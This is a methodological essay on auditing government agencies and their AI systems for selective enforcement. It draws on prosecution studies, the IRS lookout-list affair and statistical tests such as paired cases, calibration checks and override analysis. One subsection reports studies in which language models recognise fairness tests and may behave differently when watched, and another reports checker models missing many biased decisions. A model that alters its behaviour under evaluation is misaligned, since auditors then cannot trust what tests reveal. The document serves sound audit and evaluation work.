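This seriously weakens Gordon's interpretation but doesn't refute it. Every case after the ruling in these data dates from Bush's presidency, so other changes may have helped close the gap. Prosecutors also choose the charges, and similar charges can rest on evidence of different strength. Opponents faced 51% more counts than allies but pleaded guilty to only 22% more, which might mean prosecutors overcharged them. But the two groups were about equally likely to be convicted.

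### Charges before and after an election

Nyhan and Rehavi's main test compares corruption charges filed just before an election with those filed just after, which avoids having to judge how strong the cases were. Federal prosecutors held the average corruption case for nearly a year before filing charges, so they could hurry or delay. Charges against a politician do the most damage to the politician's party just before an election. About as many cases should be ready to file in the week before an election as in the week after, so a sudden change in filings on election day suggests that prosecutors chose the timing.

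The researchers obtained records of every state and local corruption case that US attorneys in the fifty states filed between February 1993 and December 2008. The records left out defendants' names, so the researchers searched court files to identify them and then looked for party ties in news reports and other public sources. They identified 1,931 of the 2,544 defendants but could link only 489 to a party, 352 of them to the Democrats.

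Among defendants charged within 24 weeks of an election, prosecutors charged 70% of the president's opponents before it, compared with 55% of the president's allies. On election day the rate of new charges against opponents dropped by about four-fifths, while the rate for allies did not change. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data also fit a fall of only a fifth. Opponents charged shortly before an election had also waited much less time to be charged than those charged shortly after, as one would expect if prosecutors had hurried the earlier cases.

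To check whether the police and the FBI had caused the pattern by sending prosecutors more cases against opponents as an election approached, Nyhan and Rehavi left out the 86 cases that had reached prosecutors within 12 weeks of an election. The estimates became less precise but stayed similar. They also found no such pattern for defendants without party ties, or around invented election dates in years without elections. Newspapers may mention a defendant's party more often during a campaign, which would add pre-election cases to the sample. This could explain the result only if newspapers did so more for opponents than for allies.

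The study is good evidence that politics influenced when prosecutors filed charges, but conviction rates gave no sign that they accepted weaker cases against opponents. An auditor could apply the same test to the dates on which an agency opens reviews of politically active grantees. The auditor would need the dates and the grantees' affiliations, but no estimate of risk.

### Convictions in states with a friendly governor

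Both of those studies examine only cases that prosecutors filed, so they would miss a prosecutor who protected allies by dropping cases against them. Davis and White (2019), in *Is justice blind?*, look for the missing cases in the total number of federal corruption convictions in each state from 1976 to 2015. Their model is roughly

expected convictions = exp(a_s + d_t + βM_st + controls).

Here a_s is the state's usual level of convictions and d_t is the national level that year. M_st is 1 if the governor belongs to the party of the president who appointed the state's US attorneys, and 0 if not. New presidents take about a year and a half on average to install their own US attorneys, so Davis and White adjust M_st in the first two years after a change of president. The controls include income, education and state population.

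Convictions were about 9% lower when the parties matched, so e^β is about 0.91. The average state had 16 convictions a year, so the difference is one or two people a year. The effect was clear under Republican presidents, but the estimate for Democratic presidents was too imprecise to support a conclusion in most versions of the model.

Davis and White show that the total number of federal criminal convictions did not depend on the governor's party. This answers the objection that the administration may simply have put fewer prosecutors in friendly states. Prosecutors there seem to have spent their time on other crimes instead. That could be a lawful choice of priorities, though it is hard to see why such a choice would depend on the governor's party.

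Davis and White also don't know which party the convicted people belonged to. The missing convictions could reflect leniency towards allies, or extra zeal against opponents in the states where the parties differed. They argue that either would be a miscarriage of justice, but an auditor would want to know which, because the remedies differ.

The counts come from an annual survey of US attorneys, which Nyhan and Rehavi consider much less reliable than case records. Random errors in the counts would tend to make the effect harder to detect. Errors could create a false effect only if prosecutors' offices reported differently depending on who was governor.

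Together, the three studies make it likely that party affects federal prosecutors' decisions, but their findings differ on whether opponents face a lower threshold. None of the studies could show what instructions, if any, the prosecutors received. In the best-known dispute about political bias at the IRS, the instruction itself became public.

### The lookout list for tax-exempt applications

American "social welfare" groups can be exempt from tax and still do some political campaigning, provided it isn't their main activity. The IRS therefore had a legitimate reason to look closely at applicants that seemed likely to campaign. In 2010 its staff began picking out these applications partly by the groups' names, and soon had a lookout list that included groups connected with the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed government spending and debt.

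The Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in May 2013 that for more than 18 months IRS staff had chosen applications for review based on the groups' names and policy positions instead of signs of campaigning. Many of the groups then faced long delays and unnecessary questions, some about donors. Of 296 applications the inspector general examined, the IRS had approved 108 by the end of 2012 and rejected none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 were still pending.

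In June 2013 the inspector general told Congress that IRS staff had set aside every application with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in the group's name, but only 6 of the 20 with "progress" or "progressive" in the name. About two-thirds of the applications that staff set aside had none of the first three terms in the name, and an IRS official cited this as a sign that the agency was not biased. But that share does not measure how many similar groups the staff had let through.

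Even a gap between 100% and 30% could have an innocent cause if Tea Party groups were more likely to campaign. The written rule is stronger evidence because it shows how staff chose the applications. Two groups with identical activities could be treated differently because of their names, even if Tea Party groups did campaign more on average.

In a second report, in 2017, the inspector general found that between 2004 and 2013 the IRS had also used terms associated with other political leanings, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and the successors of ACORN, a left-leaning network of community organisers. This weakens the claim that the IRS singled out only conservatives. It doesn't make the practice neutral, because selecting progressive groups by name is also unfair, and one entry on a list may affect hundreds of groups while another affects two. An auditor who finds such a list should read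 all of it and count the files that each entry selected.

The list did not show why IRS staff had written it. They said the names were shorthand for political cases. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2015 after finding mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive. After a two-year investigation by the Senate Finance Committee, the two parties still disagreed about whether there had been one. The IRS apologised to some conservative groups in a 2017 legal settlement.

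### Tax investigations of left-leaning groups in 2025 and 2026

Section 7217 of the US tax code forbids senior officials outside the IRS from asking it, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the inspector general, and a wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison. However, the section concerns requests about particular taxpayers, so a general instruction to examine a certain kind of organisation may fall outside it.

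In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directs federal agencies, including the IRS, to pursue the finances of what it describes as terrorist networks. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reports that the memorandum treats beliefs such as "anti-Capitalism, and anti-Christianity" as indicators of domestic terrorism.

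Government records show that the IRS has taken part in this work. The campaign group American Oversight used freedom-of-information law to obtain a list of 13 IRS employees working at an FBI centre set up to carry out the memorandum. Talking Points Memo published the details in September 2026. In November the New York Times obtained an internal IRS memo. Walker (2026) summarised it for the news site Truthout in *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups*. According to Walker, the memo states that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing organisations, but does not name them or give reasons. It also describes IRS officials reviewing the finances of people who had protested outside an immigration jail in New Jersey, and of organisations that the administration believed were funding the protests.

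Other claims are still allegations. The New York Post reported in August 2026 that Treasury officials were drawing up a "blueprint" for revoking the tax exemption of left-leaning organisations, including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. It added that officials wanted much of the work done before the November elections. Senators wrote to the Treasury asking for the blueprint and for the names of any officials who had recommended particular groups for examination (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). If the Post's report is accurate, any such recommendations might have broken section 7217.

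The government denies targeting its critics. Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, told the committee earlier in 2026 that the agency had "never" acted on the president's attacks on his opponents and that the attacks had "no influence" on it. His testimony covered the president's statements, not what the IRS did in response to a formal directive. The Justice Department has strenuously denied that its work under NSPM-7 infringes freedom of speech.

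Four investigations are too few for any of the statistical tests, and it isn't publicly known how many right-leaning groups the IRS investigated in the same period. Some or all of the four may rest on good evidence of a crime. NSPM-7 is more informative than the count, as the lookout list was, because it names beliefs as signs of terrorism and so gives officials a written reason to consider a group's views. But its text doesn't show whether it led to any of the four investigations. To find out, an auditor would need to see who proposed investigating each group, what evidence they had at the time, and which similar proposals the IRS turned down.

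The reports do not establish that AI chose any of these groups. Walker mentions facial recognition and tattoo databases, but only as tools that helped identify some of the protesters.

The ban on political requests also relies on employees to report them. Brookings' *Nonpartisanship* accuses White House officials of repeatedly trying to interfere in tax enforcement. It also cites an autumn 2025 survey in which fewer than 20% of Treasury employees were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. A lack of reports under section 7217 would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had made such a request.

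### Comparing an agency before and after a change

When an agency uses AI, an auditor can make a comparison that wasn't possible with corruption prosecutors. After new leaders arrive, or someone rewrites the instructions or installs a new version of the model, the auditor can run the same past cases through both the earlier and the current system. Because the cases are identical, any systematic difference in the results must come from the change in the system.

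Suppose a grants agency rewrites the instructions for its language model in March. An auditor takes 2,000 files from the previous year, half of them from organisations that have publicly criticised the government.

| Files flagged, out of 1,000 in each group | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critics of the government | 100 | 180 |
| Other organisations | 100 | 110 |

The new instructions raise the flag rate by 8 percentage points for critics and by 1 point for the others. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should also run the old instructions several times to see how much the totals vary by chance. The files predate the new instructions, so the organisations cannot have changed their behaviour in response.

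The difference of 7 points shows that the change increased the burden on critics relative to everyone else, but it doesn't yet show a double standard. The new instructions may include a check for undeclared foreign funding, which more of the critics happen to have. The auditor should read the new instructions and have examiners check a random sample of the newly flagged files from each group. If violations are much rarer among the critics' files, the new instructions probably hold critics to a stricter standard. A comparison of the old and new instructions will miss any bias they share.

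New leaders may instead leave the software unchanged and tell staff to pursue flags against critics and drop the rest. To detect this, the auditor has to compare whom staff actually scrutinised before and after the change in leadership, and allow for other events that could have affected those decisions. An office that the change did not affect can serve as a control.

| Organisations scrutinised | Before | After |
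|---|---:|---:|
| Office with new leaders: critics | 10% | 20% |
| Office with new leaders: others | 10% | 12% |
| Unaffected office: critics | 9% | 13% |
| Unaffected office: others | 9% | 11% |

In the office with new leaders, the gap between critics and others grew from nothing to 8 points. It also grew by 2 points in the unaffected office, perhaps because critics' spending became harder to classify in an election year. The estimated effect of the new leaders is therefore

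(8 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 6 percentage points.

When each of the eight percentages is based on 1,000 organisations, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the estimate is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The method would be useless for a few dozen prominent groups, and the auditor would have to rely on reruns and documents.

The calculation assumes that the gap would have changed by the same amount in both offices if the leaders had stayed. The auditor can check whether the gap changed similarly in both offices in earlier years, but can't prove that this would have continued. Staff cuts could make the assumption false. The IRS lost a third of its revenue agents and tax examiners in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen. If one office loses its most experienced examiners and the other doesn't, their decisions may diverge for reasons unrelated to politics.

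A national directive such as NSPM-7 may affect every office. The auditor could then use as the control a kind of case that the directive doesn't cover, though such cases are less likely to have followed the same trend. Close elections offer another comparison, since chance largely decides who wins them. Nyhan and Rehavi describe a study by Downey (2016), which found that the Labor Department's enforcement office was significantly more likely to secure the indictment of union leaders after a congressional candidate they had endorsed lost narrowly. An auditor could similarly compare organisations that backed narrow losers with those that backed narrow winners, although few agencies will have enough cases to do this.

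## Testing the AI system and the officials who use it

Software is much easier to test than people. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* explains that an auditor testing human hiring would have to gather everyone involved, give them a stack of applications and watch them decide, and that they might behave differently when watched. If an agency has kept its AI system and logged the scores, an auditor can run the system thousands of times at little cost and test it separately from the officials who act on its scores.

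### Decisions at the same score

The simplest test needs only the logs. Let S be the score that the system gave a case before an official decided what to do with it. The auditor plots

Pr(D = 1 | S = s, G = g),

the share of cases at each score that officials scrutinised, with one curve for each group. Suppose the benefits agency tells officials to review claims that score 70 or more, but lets them depart from this.

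| Logged score | Group A claims reviewed | Group B claims reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50–59 | 2% | 10% |
| 60–69 | 10% | 35% |
| 70–79 | 70% | 90% |
| 80 or more | 95% | 97% |

Officials review group B's claims more often in every score band, and the gap is widest around the cut-off. The software gave the claims within each band similar scores, so the gap must have arisen after scoring. The auditor should use narrow bands, because group B's claims might otherwise cluster near the top of each one.

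Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20, and race is not an input. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county adopted the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Among reports with the same score, similar allegations and children of similar ages, the gap was 6.4 points.

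That gap suggests a double standard but doesn't prove one, because staff may have heard something from the caller that neither the score nor the researchers' adjustments captured.

### Whether equal scores mean equal risk

The plot is also misleading if the score is skewed. Suppose the software overstates the risk in group B. Officials who drop more of group B's flagged claims may be correcting the error, but the plot will make them look lenient towards group B.

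The auditor therefore checks whether claims with the same score contain violations equally often in both groups:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

An AI system is calibrated by group if claims with the same score have the same violation rate in every group. Testing this should use results from a random control sample, because officials may pursue only the most suspicious of one group's claims at a given score, which would raise that group's violation rate among reviewed claims.

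Even a random sample may not reveal a bias in the label, which is the outcome that the designers trained the model to predict. Suppose they trained it on the agency's own findings, and examiners count an unanswered letter as a violation. Take a set of claims from each group with a true risk of 5%. Everyone in group A replies, but 10% of the blameless claimants in group B do not. The agency will record violations in 5% of group A's claims and in

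5% + (10% × 95%) = 14.5%

of group B's. The model will learn these rates and score the claims accordingly. With a cut-off of 10%, the agency will review group B's claims and leave group A's alone, although they are equally risky. The calibration check will find nothing wrong, because the scores match the findings. A random sample will match them too if the same examiners review it under the same rule. To reveal the bias, the auditor needs a better measure of violations, such as a second review by people who don't know the claimant's group.

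Designers often choose a label, the outcome a model is trained to predict, because it is convenient. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a model that scored children in a Latin American country, using data on 3.9 million of them. The score was supposed to measure a child's vulnerability, but it predicted whether the child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The designers had chosen that outcome because the model could predict it best. The Allegheny score similarly predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. If caseworkers and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the score overstates Black children's risk. Comparing Black and white children with equal scores would then understate any double standard among the staff who choose which reports to investigate.

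Bail scores also suffer from the selective labels problem, because defendants whom judges detain always appear in court, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out.

A score can also pass the check and still be unfair, even when the labels are perfectly accurate. Suppose the system uses detailed records to score group A's claims, but has no details for group B and scores each of its claims at the group's average risk of 20.5%. Group A's claims with a score of 20% contain violations 20% of the time, so the groups barely differ around that score. But with a cut-off of 10%, the agency will review all 10,000 of group B's claims, including 5,000 whose true risk is only 5%. The auditor can look for this by comparing how widely the scores are spread in each group.

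### Rerunning past cases

An auditor can run old cases through the stored system again, assuming the agency can prove that this version was in use. The auditor should first check whether each case gets the score in the log. A fixed scoring formula should reproduce every score exactly. If it doesn't, the agency may have kept the wrong version or changed some of the data, or someone may have altered scores by hand. The auditor should then check whether the mismatches mostly raised one group's scores.

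The auditor can then change one input in every case and see how the system's decisions change. Suppose the system flags 30% of group A's claims and 40% of group B's. When the auditor gives every claim the same postcode, the system flags 29% of group A's and 33% of group B's. Postcode therefore accounts for 6 points of the 10-point gap. It may still be a legitimate input if it predicts real violations, which the auditor can check in the random control sample.

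A rerun can also score decisions made before the system existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues had scores from a later version of the Allegheny model for reports going back to 2013, so they could compare reports with the same score from before 2016.

None of these tests shows why the designers built the system as they did. Cen and Alur note that an auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs learns nothing about the developers' intentions. The designers may have included postcode because they wanted to target group B, or because it was already in the database.

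### Changing one detail in a file

In a paired-case test, the auditor gives the system two versions of a file that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. For example, the auditor could make two versions of each of 1,000 claims, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B.

| Result for the pair | Number of claims |
|---|---:|
| System flags both versions | 85 |
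| System flags only the group B version | 40 |
| System flags only the group A version | 15 |
| System flags neither version | 860 |

The system flags 12.5% of the group B versions and 10% of the group A versions. If these were separate sets of 1,000 claims, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. But the versions are otherwise identical, so only the 55 split pairs matter. If the name had no effect, about half of them should go each way. The test statistic is

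(40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.4,

well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

The auditor has to choose a sign that can be changed without affecting whether the organisation broke a rule. For example, the auditor might test for religious bias by changing "Methodist" to "Muslim" in a charity's description of the congregation it serves, or for political bias by changing which party's politicians spoke at a public debate. An address is harder to use, because a different address may also imply a different rent, which a housing agency has good reason to consider.

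A name also rarely signals just one attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns. A surname may suggest wealth or education as well as ethnicity, so a difference in how the system treats two names may partly reflect class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. An auditor should therefore test several cues for each group and report all the results.

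Paired cases also miss any proxy that stays the same in both versions. If a system targets the north of a city because group B lives there, changing the names on northern claims will make no difference. With language models, the claimant's way of writing can be a proxy, and changing the name on a letter leaves it in place. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of identity in a person's writing changed models' answers in five fields, including government benefits.

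### Language models that give varying answers

A language model can give different answers about the same file, so a single pair of files proves very little. The auditor should run each version many times and compare how often the model flags it. The auditor should also submit pairs of identical copies to see how often the answers differ by chance. If the answers differ in 5% of identical pairs and 5.5% of pairs where the name was changed, the higher rate is little evidence of bias by itself. If most of the differing answers in the name-changed pairs go against one group, that is evidence of bias.

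*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much this distinction matters. Priest had language models rewrite Americans' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social status. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the person should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two were older OpenAI language models, and the third gave a probability for each remedy.

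In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, the systems were slightly more generous to complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people, but the rates at which groups received money never differed by more than 0.5 percentage points. The gaps weren't small because the systems were unresponsive to the text, since they responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to writing style. Two versions of the same complaint still got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

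An agency using such a system would treat groups almost equally on average, while some individuals would gain or lose money because of their phrasing. That is unfair, but it isn't selective enforcement. An auditor who tested a few dozen pairs could easily mistake this random variation for bias, or miss a real bias because of it.

Some of the differences may have arisen because the rewriting changed relevant facts. In a check of a sample by two other language models, one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other flagged 11.7% for changing a fact that could affect the remedy. But decisions also varied among the rewrites that passed the check.

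Priest also tried a remedy, rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut one OpenAI model's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in the system that gave probabilities and did not make individual decisions more stable. An agency that adopts a fix like this should repeat the whole audit afterwards.

A language model can also influence decisions by summarising files for officials. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this on the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. The study used a model to change the person's gender in a copy of each record, then had two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences. Gemma's mentioned men's health problems more often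 and described them more directly, and tended to play down women's needs. Officials allocate care by need, so they might give a woman less help after reading an apparently neutral summary. A benefits auditor should therefore test the summaries as well as the scores.

### Reasons and instructions

A language model will usually give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what led to it. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested ChatGPT on immigration decisions and found that it had safeguards against discrimination but still showed bias based on nationality. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can express neutral views about groups while making choices that follow stereotypes. An auditor who only searches the written reasons for mentions of religion may therefore miss religious bias in the decisions.

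Paired cases are more reliable because the auditor can check the model's stated reasons against the files. Suppose the model repeatedly flags a mosque's accounts, citing a missing receipt, but passes a church's identical accounts, which lack the same receipt. The missing receipt can't explain the difference.

The instructions given to an AI model can matter as much as the model itself. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested whether language models could use the records of 471 homeless people to predict what housing each person would find. For each kind of housing, the researchers measured how often a model correctly identified the people who found it, and how far each racial or gender group's rate was from the overall rate. Adding a cue to the prompt that emphasised each person's best previous housing increased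 one model's largest difference from 9.7 to 47 percentage points, although overall accuracy stayed the same.

The exact figure is unreliable. The researchers tested the model on only 15% of the records, or about 70 people, so a handful of them could have caused much of the change. In other versions of the experiment, the same cue had a smaller effect or reduced the largest gap. Still, the auditor can't assume that a model that was fair under one set of instructions will be fair under another.

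To tell whether bias comes from the agency's instructions or from the model, the auditor can run the same pairs twice, once with those instructions and once with plain ones that state only the legal rule. If the bias appears only with the agency's instructions, they are the likely cause. If it appears with both, it probably comes from the model.

### Using one model to check another

Some systems divide a decision among several language models and have one of them check the others. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated such a system, using GPT-4o-mini to allocate scarce hospital beds after a disaster. The patients came in pairs who were equally ill but differed in one characteristic, such as nationality or religion. In one version, a single model assessed patients, allocated beds and checked its own decisions, while in another, nine copies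 of the model divided up these tasks.

The two members of a pair got different outcomes about equally often in both versions, 6.9% of the time with one model and 6.1% with nine. The single model almost never found a fault when it checked its own work. The separate checkers found many more faults, but 30% of the biased outcomes still left no trace in the decision chain because no model had objected to them.

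The main problem was the checkers' capacity. When they could review only one case per turn, their coverage fell from 100% to 65.6%, and 43.8% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed. They judged the cases they did review about as well as before. Prioritising the riskiest decisions, such as refusals, raised coverage to 91.7% without any extra reviews.

The nine-model version had only 70 biased outcomes, so these percentages are rough. Arslan also counted every split pair as biased, without measuring how often the system would split identical patients by chance. In Priest's study, rewording alone changed up to 6.3% of decisions about money, so many of Arslan's "biased" outcomes could be random variation. The finding about capacity would still matter, because an agency whose checkers find few problems may have checked few cases.

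### When a model recognises a test

Cen and Alur argue that, unlike testing people, testing an AI system shows exactly how it would behave in practice. This is true of a fixed scoring formula but less certain for a language model, which may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Recent models often notice when they are being tested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that its new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models for discrimination by asking them to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. When the files in a request were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the files also differed in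 quality, the models volunteered this only 2% of the time.

It is less clear whether models show much less bias when they recognise a test. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 between people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also described different situations. This could mean that models are more careful when the test is obvious. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial or gender differences in any of their 36 planned comparisons, even in disguised tests. When they added artificial disparities to some of the results to check their method, it reliably detected large ones but not ones as small as those Lukk had reported.

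In the obvious tests, Vohra and Ravikiran's models always ranked the files as equal. They also did this when the files differed only in a hobby, so they may have ranked the files as equal because the files were nearly identical, rather than to appear fair.

An auditor can reduce the problem by building test files from real past cases, with the usual typing errors and missing pages, and mixing them into the agency's ordinary queue. The auditor should also plant a known bias in some of the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to learn how large a bias must be for the test to detect it.

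### Separating the software from the officials

If the software passes all these tests, officials may still create a double standard by overriding it unevenly. They can drop claims that the system flagged or add claims that it didn't. For each group,

scrutiny rate = flag rate − share dropped + share added,

with every share measured against all the group's claims. The total gap between the groups is therefore the gap in flags plus the gap in overrides.

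| 10,000 claims in each group | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System flags | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10.0 |
| Officials drop | 900 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Officials add | 70 | 180 | 1.1 |
| Officials scrutinise | 2,170 | 3,580 | 14.1 |

Here the officials' uneven treatment of the two groups accounts for 7.2 points of the 14.1-point gap. Splitting the gap into 10 points from the flags and 4.1 from the overrides understates their part. Officials drop 30% of group A's flagged claims and add 1% of its unflagged ones. If they had done the same for group B, they would have dropped 1,200 of its claims and added 60, leaving 2,860 to scrutinise, or 28.6%. The gap would then have been 6.9 points.

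The answer depends slightly on which group the auditor uses as the standard. If officials had treated group A as they treated group B, they would have scrutinised 27.6% of its claims instead of 21.7%, so their uneven treatment would account for 5.9 percentage points. The auditor should report the results from using each group as the standard.

Neither part of the gap proves a double standard. The system may flag more of group B's claims because more of them are risky, and the calibration check can help to settle whether they are. Officials may drop more of group A's flagged claims because those claims have lower scores, so the auditor should compare override rates for claims with the same score. The auditor should then examine a random sample of the dropped claims. If those from group A contain violations more often than those from group B, officials are probably being more lenient towards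 group A.

### What happened when officials could override a score

Officials depart from AI recommendations often enough that their decisions need testing as well as the system. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with a low or moderate risk score. According to a report by the American Constitution Society (2018), following every recommendation would have raised the release rate among these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

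A 2019 study described by The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black, even among defendants with the same predicted risk. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

The recommendations still influenced judges, though. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that they increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, beyond any effect of the scores. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the recommendation's designer. Enforcement officials probably have a similar incentive to follow a flag. An official who drops a flagged claim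 will have to answer for it if it proves fraudulent, and may take that risk only for claimants who seem trustworthy. If officials find members of their own group more trustworthy, their overrides will favour that group.

In Allegheny County, the tool seems to have made staff more even-handed. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that after the county introduced it, the racial gap among reports with the same score fell by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The gap fell most among the highest-risk reports, by 6 points (65%). For most of those reports, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

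The study compared the years before and after the tool was introduced, so another change in 2016 could have contributed to the improvement. But such a change would have had to affect high-risk reports most. The improvement doesn't seem to have come from investigating more families needlessly, since investigations that substantiated no allegation became about 18% less common for both Black and white children.

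GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) argues instead that staff reduced the disparity the same tool would have produced by itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison theoretical because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. The two findings can both be true, since staff with the tool may have been fairer than either staff or the tool alone. If so, the flags widened the gap and the overrides narrowed it, whereas in Kentucky the overrides widened it.

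*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which hundreds of child protection workers used a risk tool in their daily work. The trial gives some evidence that human oversight of the tool could improve both efficiency and equity. Rittenhouse and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study by Grimon and Mills, report that access to the tool reduced racial disparities in families' contact with child protection services, especially among low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children involved with the service were Black, so the trial provides less evidence about race than its size suggests.

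## What an agency must log

Most of the tests described so far work only if the agency kept the right records at the time. Nobody can reconstruct months later what an official saw on a screen, so an agency has to decide what to log before it starts using an AI system, based on what the tests require.

| Test | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Benchmark test, adjusted for other differences | Eligible pool, inputs, official's decision |
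| Comparing scrutiny at equal estimated risk | Eligible pool, inputs, official's decision, outcome |
| Outcome test | Official's decision, depth of examination, outcome, appeal |
| Combined test and threshold test | Eligible pool, official's decision, depth of examination, outcome |
| Comparing stricter and more lenient officials | Official's decision (including who decided and how they got the case), outcome |
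| Comparing cases near the cut-off | Score, threshold and queue position, official's decision, outcome |
| Random control sample and calibration check | Eligible pool, random-sample flag, score, depth of examination, outcome |
| Comparing overrides at the same score | Score, threshold, official's decision and reason |
| Reruns and paired-case tests | Inputs, model version, instructions, score |
| Comparing an agency before and after a change | Inputs, model version, instructions, official's decision, all with dates |
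| Re-examining closed cases | Inputs, evidence gathered, depth of examination, outcome |

For every test, the auditor also needs to know each person's group. A separate statistical office could hold this data and link it to the log by case number.

### One complete record

Suppose a tenant asks a benefits agency for help with the rent, and the agency reviews claims that score 70 or more. The complete record might look like this.

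| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pool | Claim 48213, one of 20,000 open on 3 March | Calculate scrutiny rates, which rules out the benchmark and combined tests |
| Inputs as seen at the time | Copy of the claim form; declared earnings £1,150 a month; employer's payroll £1,310 | Rerun the case, build paired cases or adjust for risk |
| Score or written assessment | 74; "declared earnings below payroll" | Compare decisions at the same score or check calibration |
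| Model version | Version 4.2, with its settings | Rerun the case on the right system |
| Prompt and standing instructions | Instruction set 17, in force since 1 March | Tell bias in the instructions from bias in the model |
| Threshold and queue position | Cut-off 70; 2,140th of 8,000 flagged claims | Compare cases just above and below the cut-off |
| Random-sample flag | Not drawn; chance of selection 1 in 20 | Estimate each group's true violation rate |
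| Official's decision and reason | Official 31, assigned by rota, 5 March: review, because of payroll mismatch | Detect uneven overrides or compare strict and lenient officials |
| Depth and length of examination | Letter, then home visit; four hours' work; closed 2 April | Tell whether a high hit rate reflects a harder search |
| Outcome | £160 a month undeclared; claimant replied; classed as a mistake; repayment | Calculate hit rates, which rules out the outcome test |
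| Appeal | Tribunal upheld the finding on 20 October | Compare how often tribunals overturn findings against each group |

The agency also needs to keep a record of every claim it does not review, with the last few fields empty. The fair agency in the running example reviews 8,000 of its 20,000 claims, so 12,000 records would end with the decision not to review. If the agency logged only flagged claims, an auditor would face the same problem as researchers who have records of the drivers police stopped but not of the drivers they didn't stop.

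The log needs its own copy of everything the model received, including any documents a language model read, because inputs can change after the decision. Once the examiner has finished, for example, the agency will correct the tenant's declared earnings to £1,310. If the auditor then reran the model on the corrected file, there would be no mismatch and the claim might score 20 instead of 74.

The official should enter a reason before the examination begins, because a reason written afterwards tends to match what the examiner found. The entry should include what first drew attention to the claim, such as a score, a tip-off or a request from a senior official.

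The agency also needs a register of changes to its objective, cut-off and instructions, because these are some of its most important choices and they apply to every case. Each entry should record who asked for the change, who approved it, and their reasons. An auditor who suspects that someone meant to target a group may learn more from this register than from thousands of case records.

### Making the log hard to alter

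An agency accused of selective enforcement has a motive to alter its own log. Append-only storage makes this harder because staff can add new entries but can't edit or delete old ones. If a tribunal reverses a finding, for example, the agency adds an entry and leaves the original in place. But whoever runs the storage may be able to bypass this restriction, so the agency should also file evidence of the log's contents with an outside body, such as a national audit office.

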